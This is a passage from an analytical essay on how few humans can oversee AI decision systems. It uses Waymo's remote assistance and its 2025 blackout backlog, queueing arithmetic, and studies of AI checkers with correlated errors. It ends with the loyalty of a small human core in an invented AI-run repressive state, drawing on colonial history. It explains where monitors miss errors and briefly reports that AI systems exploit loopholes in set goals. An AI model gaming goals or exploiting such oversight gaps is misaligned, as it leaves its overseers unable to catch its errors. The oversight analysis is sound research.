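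Waymo's assistants only answer requests from the cars and do not watch them. Waymo describes the work in a letter to Senator Markey, published with other companies' replies and Interiano (2026) in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. An exchange typically lasts seconds, and the assistant then returns to a shared pool to take a request from any other car. Requests range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Waymo adds that its cars sometimes send requests even when they could confidently proceed, and that most of the time a car resolves the question by itself.

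The most important figure is how often people help the cars, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that all seven companies refused to disclose it. Without it, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the 70 assistants are rushed or mostly idle, and so whether they could look after 4,000 cars or 40,000.

Waymo's other figures do set an upper limit on how much help the assistants can give. Seventy assistants on duty day and night provide 11,760 hours of work a week, during which the cars give more than 400,000 rides. Even if the assistants spent all of that time helping, they could give each ride no more than about 1.8 minutes on average. A taxi driver works for the whole ride, so the saving in labour is large, but it depends on a car that can handle nearly all of the ride alone.

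The ratio of 43 also includes only the people on duty. A week has 168 hours, so if each employee works 35 of them, keeping one desk staffed around the clock takes 4.8 employees (168/35). Waymo would then need about 336 people to keep 70 on duty, or one for every nine cars.

Other companies' working hours suggest that 35 hours a week is a reasonable assumption. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that its specialists work 12-hour shifts, alternating between four days a week and three. That averages 42 hours a week before breaks, so staffing one desk around the clock takes four employees. Tesla's operators typically spend 7.5 hours of a shift in their seats and work no more than five days in a row. A five-day week would give 37.5 hours, which means about 4.5 employees per desk. Holidays, illness and training would raise both staffing figures. At 4 to 4.8 employees per desk, Waymo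 has about nine to eleven cars per assistant employed, not counting trainers, managers and the crews who fetch stranded cars.

The same arithmetic applies to the invented state's core of 500. If each member reviews for six hours a day, every day, and the core spreads these hours evenly around the clock, only 125 people, a quarter of the core, are working at any moment. Together they can review 1,250 cases an hour.

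Waymo's growth may eventually show whether better AI lets one person supervise more cars. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, cites a Semafor report that the fleet had reached roughly 4,000 cars by October 2026 and that Waymo wanted 20,000. At 43 cars per assistant, a fleet that size would need about 470 people on duty and more than 2,200 on the payroll. If Waymo runs it with far fewer, either the cars will need help less often or the company will have decided to let them wait longer for it.

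### Queues and shared causes

A span calculated from averages assumes that requests arrive evenly. They don't, and even a reviewer with enough time for the day's work will sometimes have several cases waiting. In the standard mathematical model of a queue, requests arrive at random and take varying amounts of time. If a reviewer is busy for a share u of the day and a review takes t minutes on average, the average wait is

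t × u/(1 − u).

If each review takes six minutes, cases wait an average of 24 minutes for a reviewer who is busy 80 per cent of the time and nearly two hours for one who is busy 95 per cent of the time. Keeping reviewers that busy therefore adds a long delay to any decision that has to wait for approval.

A shared pool like Waymo's almost removes this problem. If all 125 reviewers on duty take cases from one queue and are busy 95 per cent of the time, the same model gives an average wait of about half a minute, because somebody is nearly always about to become free. Random changes in demand also matter less in a large pool. If an average of 1,190 unrelated requests arrive each hour, the actual number will rarely be more than about a hundred above or below that. A ruler might conclude that the core needs very little spare capacity.

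That conclusion holds only while the requests are unrelated, because a shared cause can produce many at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they sometimes ask a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog.

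In a later filing to California's transport regulator, Waymo (2026) says the first signals failed around noon and caused its cars no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars stood at intersections waiting for answers, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and stepped up efforts to park the cars or call them back.

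During the outage, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and after over 96 per cent of these the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out that other traffic caused some of the stops, so the total overstates the effect of the backlog. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, probably counting stops as cars. It also reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

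The backlog also held up the city's emergency dispatchers, who might have helped clear it. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), prepared with the city's emergency services, says that dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 p.m. and 8 p.m. They spent most of that time on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The power cut had also raised the number of emergency calls to about 40 per cent above the daily average, so the dispatchers had less time than usual to wait on the phone.

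SFMTA received the most reports of problem cars between 6 p.m. and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. Some of the stalled cars also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, noted that somebody might have to free particular cars before others could move, which is hard for a system that handles each car separately. On an ordinary day, an assistant can take the cars' problems in any order because they have little to do with one another, but in a traffic jam the relationships between subordinates that Graicunas counted start to matter.

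Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and that this was an "operational management failure". Waymo's explanation fits that description. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and that they had worked in smaller outages. A rule for when cars ask for confirmation can work with a few hundred cars but overwhelm the assistants when the fleet is much larger, even if each car asks no more often.

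The fixes Waymo described to the regulator mostly reduce how often its cars request confirmation. The company can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there need less confirmation, and an alert warns staff when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase. At a city hearing in March 2026, according to SFCTA, Waymo declined to say when it would expand its capacity to respond or to give its ratio of remote operators to cars.

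### Setting the span by the peak

Unrest would produce the same kind of surge in hybrid enforcement. During a march through the capital, thousands of AI decisions would involve the same unfamiliar circumstances at once. Cameras would record crowds where there are normally none, people would turn up in districts they never visit, and officials would ask for exceptions to the travel rules. Opponents might also learn which behaviour confuses the AI and do it together.

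Suppose the 125 reviewers on duty in the invented state are busy 95 per cent of the time when a protest triples the number of cases. About 3,560 cases now arrive each hour, but the reviewers can handle only 1,250. After three hours, about 6,900 cases are waiting, and a new one will wait about five and a half hours. Once the protest ends and the workload returns to normal, the reviewers have time for only about 60 extra cases an hour, so they need more than four and a half days to clear the backlog.

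If the core is normally busy only half the time, the same protest leaves about 1,900 cases waiting, which the reviewers clear in three hours. But each reviewer then covers only about half as many decisions on an ordinary day. To avoid any backlog, the reviewers could normally be busy no more than a third of the time. In general, if the core must keep up with a surge of k times the normal load, each person can supervise only 1/k as many AI systems as the average load suggests.

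The ruler could call in people who are off duty. With all 500 members at their desks, the core could review 5,000 cases an hour, enough for an afternoon's protest if everyone can get to work. It would not be enough for a long protest, because members working twelve hours a day could review 60,000 cases a day, while a tripled load would bring about 85,000. The reviewers would also miss more errors as they tired.

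Waymo's remedies would work less well for a ruler. The company could stop carrying passengers for a night, but a ruler who suspended policing during an uprising might not be able to resume it. Making the AI ask less often also works better for traffic lights than for protests. In a blackout, nearly every car has the same question and needs the same answer, so one piece of information about the region can replace thousands of replies. A ruler with a clear policy for protests, such as fining everyone in a certain square, could also settle many cases with one instruction. But that instruction would not identify the plain-clothes police, foreign diplomats or children of generals in the square. Without more answers from the core, the AI would have to decide those cases alone, when a mistake could bring more people into the streets.

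### Why checkable work permits a wider span

Programmers who use AI can already supervise many agents at once. Whether a ruler's officials could do the same depends on how easily someone can check the agents' work. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish tasks whose results are easy to verify, such as computer code that a formal proof can check, from those that need either a highly trusted worker or expensive oversight. They also expect the best number of agents per supervisor to be lower for sensitive tasks than for routine ones.

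Garicano's formula shows how much automatic checks can help. Suppose an AI agent finishes one change to a program every hour, and an engineer needs half an hour to review a change. If the engineer reviews every change, the span is two agents. Now suppose automatic tests run on each change and send failures back to the agent, so the engineer needs to review only 4 per cent of changes. The span rises to 50. The tests also catch errors in work the agent was confident about and so would not have escalated.

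Translating a program into another programming language is especially easy to check, because a computer can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results. Most programming work has no such reference to compare against. A test checks only what its author thought of, so an agent that passes every test may still have left a security hole. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that AI systems sometimes exploit loopholes in the goals people set for them, scoring well without doing what was intended.

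Some enforcement decisions, like code, can be checked automatically. A computer can check whether a fine matches the published rate, whether the car's number plate belongs to the person fined, and whether the same person has been fined twice for one offence. But no test can establish that a student is dangerous by the ruler's largely unwritten standard, so the reviewer has to investigate.

The table applies the formula to three kinds of decision. It assumes that a reviewer works six hours a day. The review times and the shares of decisions passed up to the reviewer are invented.

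| Decision | Time per review | Share passed up | Decisions covered per reviewer per day | The same, if the core must keep up with a threefold surge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking fine with a clear photograph | 1 minute | 0.5% | 72,000 | 24,000 |
| Travel permit | 6 minutes | 3% | 2,000 | about 670 |
| Whether a student is dangerous | 3 hours | 10% | 20 | about 7 |

At the rates in the table, 14 reviewers could cover a million parking fines a day. But if 1% of those million decisions were instead about whether somebody is dangerous, those 10,000 decisions would occupy all 500 members of the core, and a threefold surge in such decisions would require 1,500 people. The ruler could have each person supervise more AI systems by having the AI refer fewer of these cases to humans, but these are the cases in which a mistake would harm him most.

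## Using AI to review AI for the human core

The human core could cover more decisions if another AI system read them first. In layered review, one AI system does most of the work and a second, the *checker*, examines every decision. The core sees only the cases that the checker disputes, a few sampled decisions, and AI-written summaries of the rest.

### What a checker adds

Suppose the invented state's checker disputes 89 per cent of wrong decisions, the same share as the dangerous commands that Anthropic's classifier blocked, and 2 per cent of correct ones. Each day the core then receives 8,900 of the 10,000 errors, along with 19,800 correct decisions, and its 500 members have time to review them all. If the members recognise 80 per cent of the errors they see and fix 90 per cent of those in time, the relief factor is about 2.8. It falls to about 2.2 if they also reverse 5 per cent of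 the correct decisions they see.

The span depends heavily on false alarms. A checker that disputed 5 per cent of correct decisions would send the core 58,400 cases a day, nearly twice what it can review. One that disputed 0.2 per cent would send about 10,900, and the same 500 people could cover about 2.8 million decisions a day.

Layered review also moves the reliability requirement to the checker. If the checker misses an error, the core sees it only if it happens to be in a sample. A checker that misses 11 per cent of errors therefore limits the relief factor to about 9, even if the core makes no mistakes. A factor of 50 would require a checker that misses no more than 2 per cent.

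### When two checkers miss the same errors

The obvious remedy is a second checker, with the core reviewing any case that either one disputes. If each checker misses a share m of errors, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m).

The correlation is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the checkers always miss the same errors. The table shows the result for two checkers that each miss 11 per cent of errors.

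| Correlation between misses | Share of errors both miss | Errors both miss per day | Highest possible relief factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 121 | 83 |
| 0.25 | 3.7% | 366 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 6.1% | 610 | 16 |
| 0.75 | 8.6% | 855 | 12 |
| 1 | 11% | 1,100 | 9 |

An independent second checker would catch 89 per cent of what the first one missed, but if their misses have a correlation of 0.5, it catches fewer than half. A second checker also adds false alarms. If each checker wrongly disputes 2 per cent of correct decisions, independently of the other, together they send the core about 39,200 correct decisions a day, more than it can review.

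### How often AI systems share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

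Later work suggests this is still true of much newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If the misses of the invented state's two checkers were that correlated, 6.7 per cent of errors would get past both. Buying the checkers from different companies might not help much, because the leading models' errors were about as correlated across companies as among three of Google's Gemini models.

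The errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small *open-weight* models, which anyone can download. This makes even a weak checker useful. The small models were wrong about a third of the time, but if one of them missed 34 per cent of errors and its misses had a correlation of 0.07 with those of the first checker, the two together would miss only 4.8 per cent. However, if it also disputed 34 per cent of correct decisions, it would send the core more than 330,000 false alarms a day.

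Larger panels quickly stop helping. A common estimate of how many independent judges a panel of n is worth is

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which can never exceed 1/ρ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar models would be worth more than about 2.6. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9 per cent of the time. With independent errors, they would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time.

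A majority vote of several models can be less accurate than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of legal questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but nobody could have known which model to trust on each question without already having the answers.

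In such tests, models sometimes agree on a "wrong" answer because the test itself is flawed. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found such cases among questions that all or nearly all of 37 models got wrong, so measured correlations may be somewhat too high. These shared errors still matter to a ruler, though, because a written rule, like a flawed answer key, may not match what he wants. Every AI system may then read the rule in the same sensible way and be wrong by his standard.

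The checker can also share faults with the AI doing the bulk work. If both misread a new curfew rule the same way, the checker disputes none of the resulting fines. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer. A catch rate of 89 per cent on one system's errors may therefore not hold for another's.

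### What disputes and summaries leave out

Suppose the daily summary reports that the core confirmed 8,900 errors among the disputed cases. The AI may have made 10,000 errors, of which the checker missed 1,100, or 50,000, of which the checker missed 41,100. The summary would be the same either way, so people who see only the cases AI selects cannot estimate the error rate.

The core can tell the two situations apart only by drawing undisputed cases at random and reading the original records. In 600 such cases, it would expect to find about one error in the first situation and about 25 in the second. Those reviews would take ten members a day.

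The reviewers' own mistakes make the result less reliable. Reviewers who catch 80 per cent of errors but also wrongly reject 5 per cent of correct decisions would report about 30 errors in the first situation and 49 in the second. That difference is enough to identify a terrible checker, but not to confirm that a good one lets through only one error in about 900 undisputed decisions.

More AI checking cannot remove the need for these human reviews. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction can reduce the number of known-answer cases needed by more than half. The core could perhaps replace 300 of the 600 reviews with AI verdicts but would still have to do the other 300.

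Summaries also seem poorly suited to finding individual mistakes. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints. AI highlighting cut their time by 30 per cent with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone made them neither faster nor better.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checking an AI agent's work missed small but important errors when they saw its steps interspersed with summaries. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A human core using such a display might also become more confident in its judgements without becoming more accurate.

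### Whether AI help improves human judgement

A core that reviews disputed cases would probably use AI to help decide them. People with such help do not reliably outperform the AI working alone. Chatrath and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which combinations of humans and AI did worse on average than the better of humans or AI alone.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the clearest successes, from a test of fact-checking at Google DeepMind. An AI system judged whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were accurate and was right 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 80.6 per cent for a majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI 60.5. Giving people only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent, and also showing them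 evidence the AI had found raised it to 91.3.

The kind of help made a large difference. Evidence and search results alone improved people's judgements when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made people less accurate than unaided raters on the sentences the AI had got wrong. The researchers also showed people two opposing AI arguments, much like what a core member would see in a dispute between the worker and the checker. People were not misled by the AI's mistakes, but they were no more accurate than people without help.

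These benefits faded with practice. In a later round, the accuracy of unaided raters had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent, and showing raters the evidence no longer helped. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate overall on the low-confidence sentences. Members of the core would review cases every day, so the later results are probably the better guide to their performance.

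Two later studies covered a wider range of tasks and found less benefit. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected answers from more than 420 people on questions about science, long documents and deception, among other subjects. GPT-5-mini alone was right 68.9 per cent of the time, and the best way of dividing the questions between the AI and people raised this to 69.3 per cent. There was little to gain because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions. In the deception tasks, the AI's confidence predicted which of its answers were wrong no better than chance.

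The second study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), draws on 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three unaided people were right 62.5 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3 per cent of the time. The groups and the model made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78 per cent of the time.

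AI help reduced this advantage. When people chose from up to three answers Sonnet suggested, their accuracy fell to 61.7 per cent, below both Sonnet alone and people alone. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent. In a different method, Google's Gemini split each question into parts and filled in most of them. This raised overall accuracy to 64.5 per cent but caused a similar drop on the questions Gemini got wrong.

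Shi and colleagues say that this comparison does not identify the causal effect of the help. On two of the eight sets of questions, the AI could search the web when answering alone but not when helping people, which may explain part of the loss. Still, if the share of errors that members of the invented core recognise fell in the same proportion, from 80 to about 45 per cent, the relief factor would drop from 2.8 to about 1.6.

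AI help looks more promising in court work, which is closer to what the core would do. Worledge and colleagues studied Los Angeles cases in which a company that has bought a debt from the original lender wins by default, usually because the debtor never responds. Court attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, and an audit of 188 cases the court had granted found that 4 per cent should have failed outright. The researchers built an AI assistant that checks each legal requirement and cites the passages it relies on. In an experiment with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0 per cent more accurate and 25.9 per cent faster.

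The assistant helped most with requirements that involved long document searches. A core could expect similar gains where a written rule settles the case and the file contains the evidence, as with many fines, but probably not when judging whether a student is dangerous. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) cautions that most experiments on human oversight use artificial tasks, so any of these figures could be different in daily work.

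### Whether the people still matter

Supporters of layered review can argue that a small human core has no alternative to it. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) starts from the *law of requisite variety*, the control-theory principle that a regulator can keep a system within bounds only if its range of responses matches the range of disturbances. A few people cannot match a large fleet of AI agents unaided, so they need enough help from machines to handle the agents' busiest moments. On this view, a tiny core can work if its AI checkers are good enough.

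But an AI reviewer with the same blind spots as the AI it checks can cover more decisions without catching more kinds of error. Sceptics can add that the human core would then depend on systems it cannot check. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch AI errors, and Chatrath and colleagues note that mandatory human oversight can give false assurance when reviewers cannot do the checking. There is some evidence that people may catch errors a second model would miss. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between human and AI errors, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's errors and Gemini's. Yet the AI help that lets a few people keep up also makes their mistakes more like the AI's.

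Which side is right depends largely on how often the checker raises false alarms. Suppose the invented state let its checker overrule decisions without asking anyone, and 90 per cent of its justified corrections came in time. If it also wrongly flagged 2 per cent of correct decisions, about 21,800 decisions a day would end up wrong, more than with no review. If the human core settled the disputes instead, about 4,600 would end up wrong. People are indispensable here because they reject most of the false alarms.

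If the checker improved until it disputed only 0.1 per cent of correct decisions, it would leave about 3,000 wrong decisions a day by itself and about 3,600 if the core reviewed its disputes, because the core dismisses a fifth of the errors that the checker correctly finds. On these assumptions, the core's review increases errors once the checker disputes less than about 0.17 per cent of correct decisions. A ruler with a checker that good would get fewer errors by taking the core off individual disputes. Its members could instead review random cases to measure how many errors the checker misses, which the checker cannot do itself.

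## How large and how loyal the human core can be

A larger core can check more cases, but it also has more people who might refuse an order, leak it or demand something in return for carrying it out. The ruler of the invented state dismissed ten thousand clerks partly to remove that risk, and each reviewer he hires reintroduces a little of it.

### The chance that somebody defects

Suppose each member has a chance p of defecting in a given year, whatever the others do. In a core of N people, the chance that at least one defects is

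1 − (1 − p)^N.

The table assumes that p is 1 per cent and that each member reviews 60 cases a day, as in the earlier examples.

| Members | Cases reviewed per day | Expected defectors per year | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,200 | 0.2 | 18% | 87% |
| 100 | 6,000 | 1 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 500 | 30,000 | 5 | over 99% | over 99.9% |

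The last column assumes that the ruler replaces anyone who leaves. A core of 500 would be as safe as a core of 20 only if each member's yearly chance of defecting were about 0.04 per cent.

The 1 per cent figure is invented, and real people do not defect independently, because they share grievances, watch one another and notice when the ruler looks weak. Suppose all 500 members defect together in one year out of a hundred, and none defects in any other year. Each member's yearly chance of defecting is still 1 per cent, but the chance of at least one defection in a given year falls from over 99 per cent to 1 per cent. When defection does happen, though, the ruler loses the entire core. Arendt's example of the Hungarian revolution, where the weapons changed hands within hours, looks more like this second pattern.

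### What one defector can do

Most defectors in a core of 500 would do little damage. With the well-chosen queue from the earlier examples, each reviewer sees about 16 errors and 44 correct decisions a day. A saboteur could leave all 16 errors uncorrected and add 44 more by reversing the correct decisions. Five saboteurs would raise the day's wrong decisions from 5,340 to about 5,600, and the ruler might not notice.

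A member of the core who can read every file is more dangerous than one with less access, because he needs only an afternoon to copy the list of people the state plans to arrest. Access to the AI's instructions is more dangerous still, because a single change to them affects a million decisions a day.

The ruler's risk therefore depends less on the size of the core than on how many of its members have this kind of access. If only five of the 500 do, the chance that at least one of them defects in a year is about 5 per cent. Those five also have strong bargaining power, especially if nobody else knows how to do their work.

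Requiring two signatures for a dangerous order, much as Forethought proposes as a safeguard against coups, makes the order harder to misuse but easier to block. If each signatory has a 1 per cent chance of defecting in a given year, the chance that both do is one in ten thousand. But the chance that at least one defects, and can block the order by refusing to sign, is about 2 per cent.

### Why a ruler might want less able people

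The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled the choice between loyal and able subordinates in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). In their model, a ruler relies on a vizier to deal with an enemy whose strength the ruler cannot see. A competent vizier is better at judging that strength, and so better at recognising when he would gain by betraying the ruler. A less competent one is more likely to stay loyal and costs less to keep. The ruler still avoids complete fools, who would waste resources because they cannot tell a weak enemy from a strong one.

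In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two economists called this a "toy model", useful for understanding roughly how things work but often impractical for precise forecasts.

Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, reaches a similar result in a different way. In each period of his model, a subordinate does a job, such as running economic policy, and also chooses how loyal to be, which affects the dictator's chance of survival. If the dictator falls, the next one may hire someone who is out of work. In the model, less competent subordinates are more loyal because they can expect less from a new ruler.

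Dictators in this model who care a lot about economic performance hire more competent people and lose power sooner. Those who care more about the distant future, or gain less from competence, hire less competent people. Zakharov notes that the model fits the observation that long-lasting dictators do not deliver better economic results, but this is fairly weak support because many other things could explain it.

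Hybrid enforcement could lead a ruler to favor either loyalty or ability when choosing the human core. If AI does most of the skilled work, a ruler gains less from able humans, and Zakharov's model implies that the ruler will choose loyal but mediocre people more often. But if the humans are there to catch the AI's mistakes, their ability may matter more than a clerk's did.

In a later model, Egorov and Sonin argue that repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. Repression reduces the threat to the ruler but makes losing power worse for him, so he puts more weight on loyalty and less on competence. They had in mind disasters such as Mao's Great Leap Forward, where better-informed subordinates could not stop the decision. If AI made repression easier, the same process could fill the core with people less able to supervise the AI.

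### The guardianship dilemma

An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow one, a problem political scientists call the *guardianship dilemma*. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites a count in which coups caused more than two-thirds of the irregular changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. The paper's model suggests that the usual account is incomplete, because a general who seizes power also inherits the ruler's enemies.

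The model measures everything against the value of ruling in person, which it sets at 1. A loyal general receives a smaller benefit b, and attempting a coup costs him c. Let S be the chance that the coup succeeds and P the chance that the general's army then defeats the outside threat. Loyalty is worth bP to him and a coup is worth SP − c, so he stays loyal if

P(S − b) ≤ c.

McMahon and Slantchev use a benefit of 0.25 and a cost of 0.30 in their illustrations. If the army is four times as strong as the ruler's guards, a coup has an 80 per cent chance of success. If the outside enemy is only as strong as the guards, the army also has an 80 per cent chance of defeating it. With these values, the left side of the formula is 0.44, so the general rebels. If the enemy is instead as strong as the army, the chance of defeating it falls to 50 per cent, the left side falls to 0.275, and the general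 stays loyal.

In this model, coups never happen when the ruler knows how serious the threat is. The ruler picks the most capable general from a group that already does well under the regime, and if necessary gives him a smaller army. Coups happen when only the general knows the size of the threat. The ruler may then wrongly believe the threat is large and give the general enough force for a coup, which the general will carry out if he knows the threat is small.

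McMahon and Slantchev reject the idea that rulers hire incompetent people to stay safe. In their model, competence costs the ruler nothing extra, while military resources are expensive, so a ruler does better with a good general and a small army than with a bad general and a large one. They also object that competence in Egorov and Sonin's model has nothing to do with a vizier's ability to defeat the enemy.

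McMahon and Slantchev take their evidence from Iraq. Many of the officers Saddam Hussein had chosen for their ties to his party performed badly after the invasion of Iran in 1980, and he replaced them. If he had wanted able generals only for the emergency, one would expect him to have removed the successful ones once the war ended. McMahon and Slantchev traced the 27 men besides Hussein who served in the high command in 1987 and 1988. In the next two years or so, 11 kept their posts, eight were promoted, two retired and two died. The fate of the other four is unknown, but even if Hussein purged them all, he kept 76 per cent of those still alive.

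McMahon and Slantchev call this evidence only suggestive. It covers one country over a short period and concerns generals whose ability a war had already tested. The model assumes the ruler can see who is competent, but Hussein's first appointments show how badly a ruler can misjudge competence.

Gehlbach describes work in progress with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja that extends the dilemma to a right-hand man who can himself try to become the dictator. Paine (2022) adds that soldiers can betray a ruler by failing to defend him against a popular uprising. He argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact, and so have less reason to save the old regime.

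A reviewer can do something similar by approving everything. That would be very hard to distinguish from inattention, since 86 per cent of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command with no disloyal motive.

### What this means for reviewers

Competence can matter more than loyalty in ordinary review. Suppose the ruler can choose between 500 able reviewers, who recognise 80 per cent of errors and wrongly reverse 5 per cent of correct decisions, and 500 trusted but less able reviewers, who recognise 40 per cent of errors and wrongly reverse 10 per cent of correct decisions. With the well-chosen queue, the able core corrects 5,760 errors a day in time and adds 1,100, a net reduction of 4,660. The trusted core corrects 2,880 and adds 2,200, a net reduction of 680. Even if 85 per cent of the able reviewers quietly approved everything, the rest would achieve a slightly larger net reduction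 than the entire trusted core.

That comparison holds only for routine cases. When the decision is about the plotting general's travel permit, one able traitor can do more harm than hundreds of honest reviewers can prevent. A ruler might hire able people and limit what each can do, as in McMahon and Slantchev's model. But a reviewer who sees only isolated files is less likely to notice that ten harmless-looking permits belong to the same conspiracy. And people who can repair or retrain the AI need wide access to do their jobs.

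A core drawn from a privileged group can be competent and still lack local knowledge. McMahon and Slantchev think such a group will usually contain competent people, because privilege often brings better education. But that education doesn't teach the slang of a poor district, or which families there have been feuding for years. People who know these things tend to live in the district, and they may warn relatives who are targets of enforcement.

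Sharing a pool of reviewers also helps less when the reviewers are specialists. If the invented state has 20 districts that each need their own reviewers, a core of 500 provides 25 per district, with only five or six on duty at a time. A core of 20 provides one per district, and the ruler can see very little in a district while its reviewer is asleep, ill or disloyal.

Loyal reviewers may still hide bad news. If the AI's error rate is 1 per cent, a random sample of 600 decisions should contain about six errors. Reviewers who fear blame for the AI's failures might report only three. The ruler would then think the AI errs half as often as it does, and perhaps let it settle more cases alone. Bad news passes through fewer layers in a small core than in the Chinese bureaucracy described earlier, but the ruler also has fewer independent accounts to compare.

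The core will usually also know more than the ruler about unrest. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, this is when coups occur. Members who exaggerated the danger could gain wider powers. If they then turned on the ruler, they would face a weaker enemy than he believed.

### The British in India

The Indian Civil Service, the senior administration of British India, had about a thousand members at the start of the twentieth century for a population of almost 300 million, or one for every 300,000 people. David Killingray, reviewing a book by the historian Anthony Kirk-Greene, dates the service, nicknamed the "steel frame", to 1858 and lists famine control and communal disturbances among its particular duties. Its members toured their districts, heard appeals and inspected records, while hundreds of thousands of Indian clerks, policemen and village officials did the daily work.

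Armed force needed a much larger core. In 1857, when much of the Bengal army rebelled, India had roughly one British soldier for every five Indian ones. The Peel Commission, which the government set up to reorganise the army, recommended one for every two in Bengal and one for every three in Madras and Bombay. The British also kept nearly all the artillery. By the mid-1860s, about 60,000 British soldiers served alongside roughly twice as many Indian ones.

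These two ratios measure different things. One administrator could oversee 300,000 people because he supervised work that others did, whereas the soldiers had to be able to defeat troops on their own side. That arrangement lasted for decades but did not remove the risk of mutiny. In February 1946, 18 months before independence, some 20,000 sailors of the Royal Indian Navy mutinied. By then, about half of the Indian Civil Service was Indian, so the core no longer consisted entirely of outsiders.

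### The "thin white line" in Africa

Kirk-Greene coined the phrase "thin white line" for Britain's colonial administrators in Africa. *The Economic Legacies of the 'Thin White Line'* (Richens, 2009) counts barely 3,000 British, French and Belgian administrators in the late 1930s for an African population of nearly 90 million, or about one for every 30,000 people. *The faint imprint of European* (2013), a blog post reprinting a passage by Martin Meredith, gives figures for individual territories.

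| Territory | Administrators | Population | People per administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Nigeria at the start of British rule | 9 | 10 million | 1.1 million |
| Nigeria, late 1930s | under 400 | 20 million | over 50,000 |
| Sudan | 140 | over 9 million | over 64,000 |
| French West Africa | 385 | 15 million | 39,000 |
| British tropical Africa | 1,200 | 43 million | 36,000 |

In northern Nigeria, Frederick Lugard also had a regiment of 3,000 African soldiers under European officers. According to *UK Government*, a National Archives blog post on how many officials ran the empire, local elites did much of the day-to-day governing under an implicit threat of military intervention.

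Richens explains that European colonisers could not simply give orders because they ruled through chiefs, customary courts and traditional rights to land. Where there was no chief, any chief they created had to be acceptable to the community. Officials therefore had to study each people's history before reorganising its government. Once they accepted tradition as a source of authority, it limited them as well, and rivals for land or office argued over what the tradition was. One official in Ghana complained that making up new traditions had become "a rural industry". In the 1930s, Ghanaian chiefs organised farmers to withhold their cocoa from the market.

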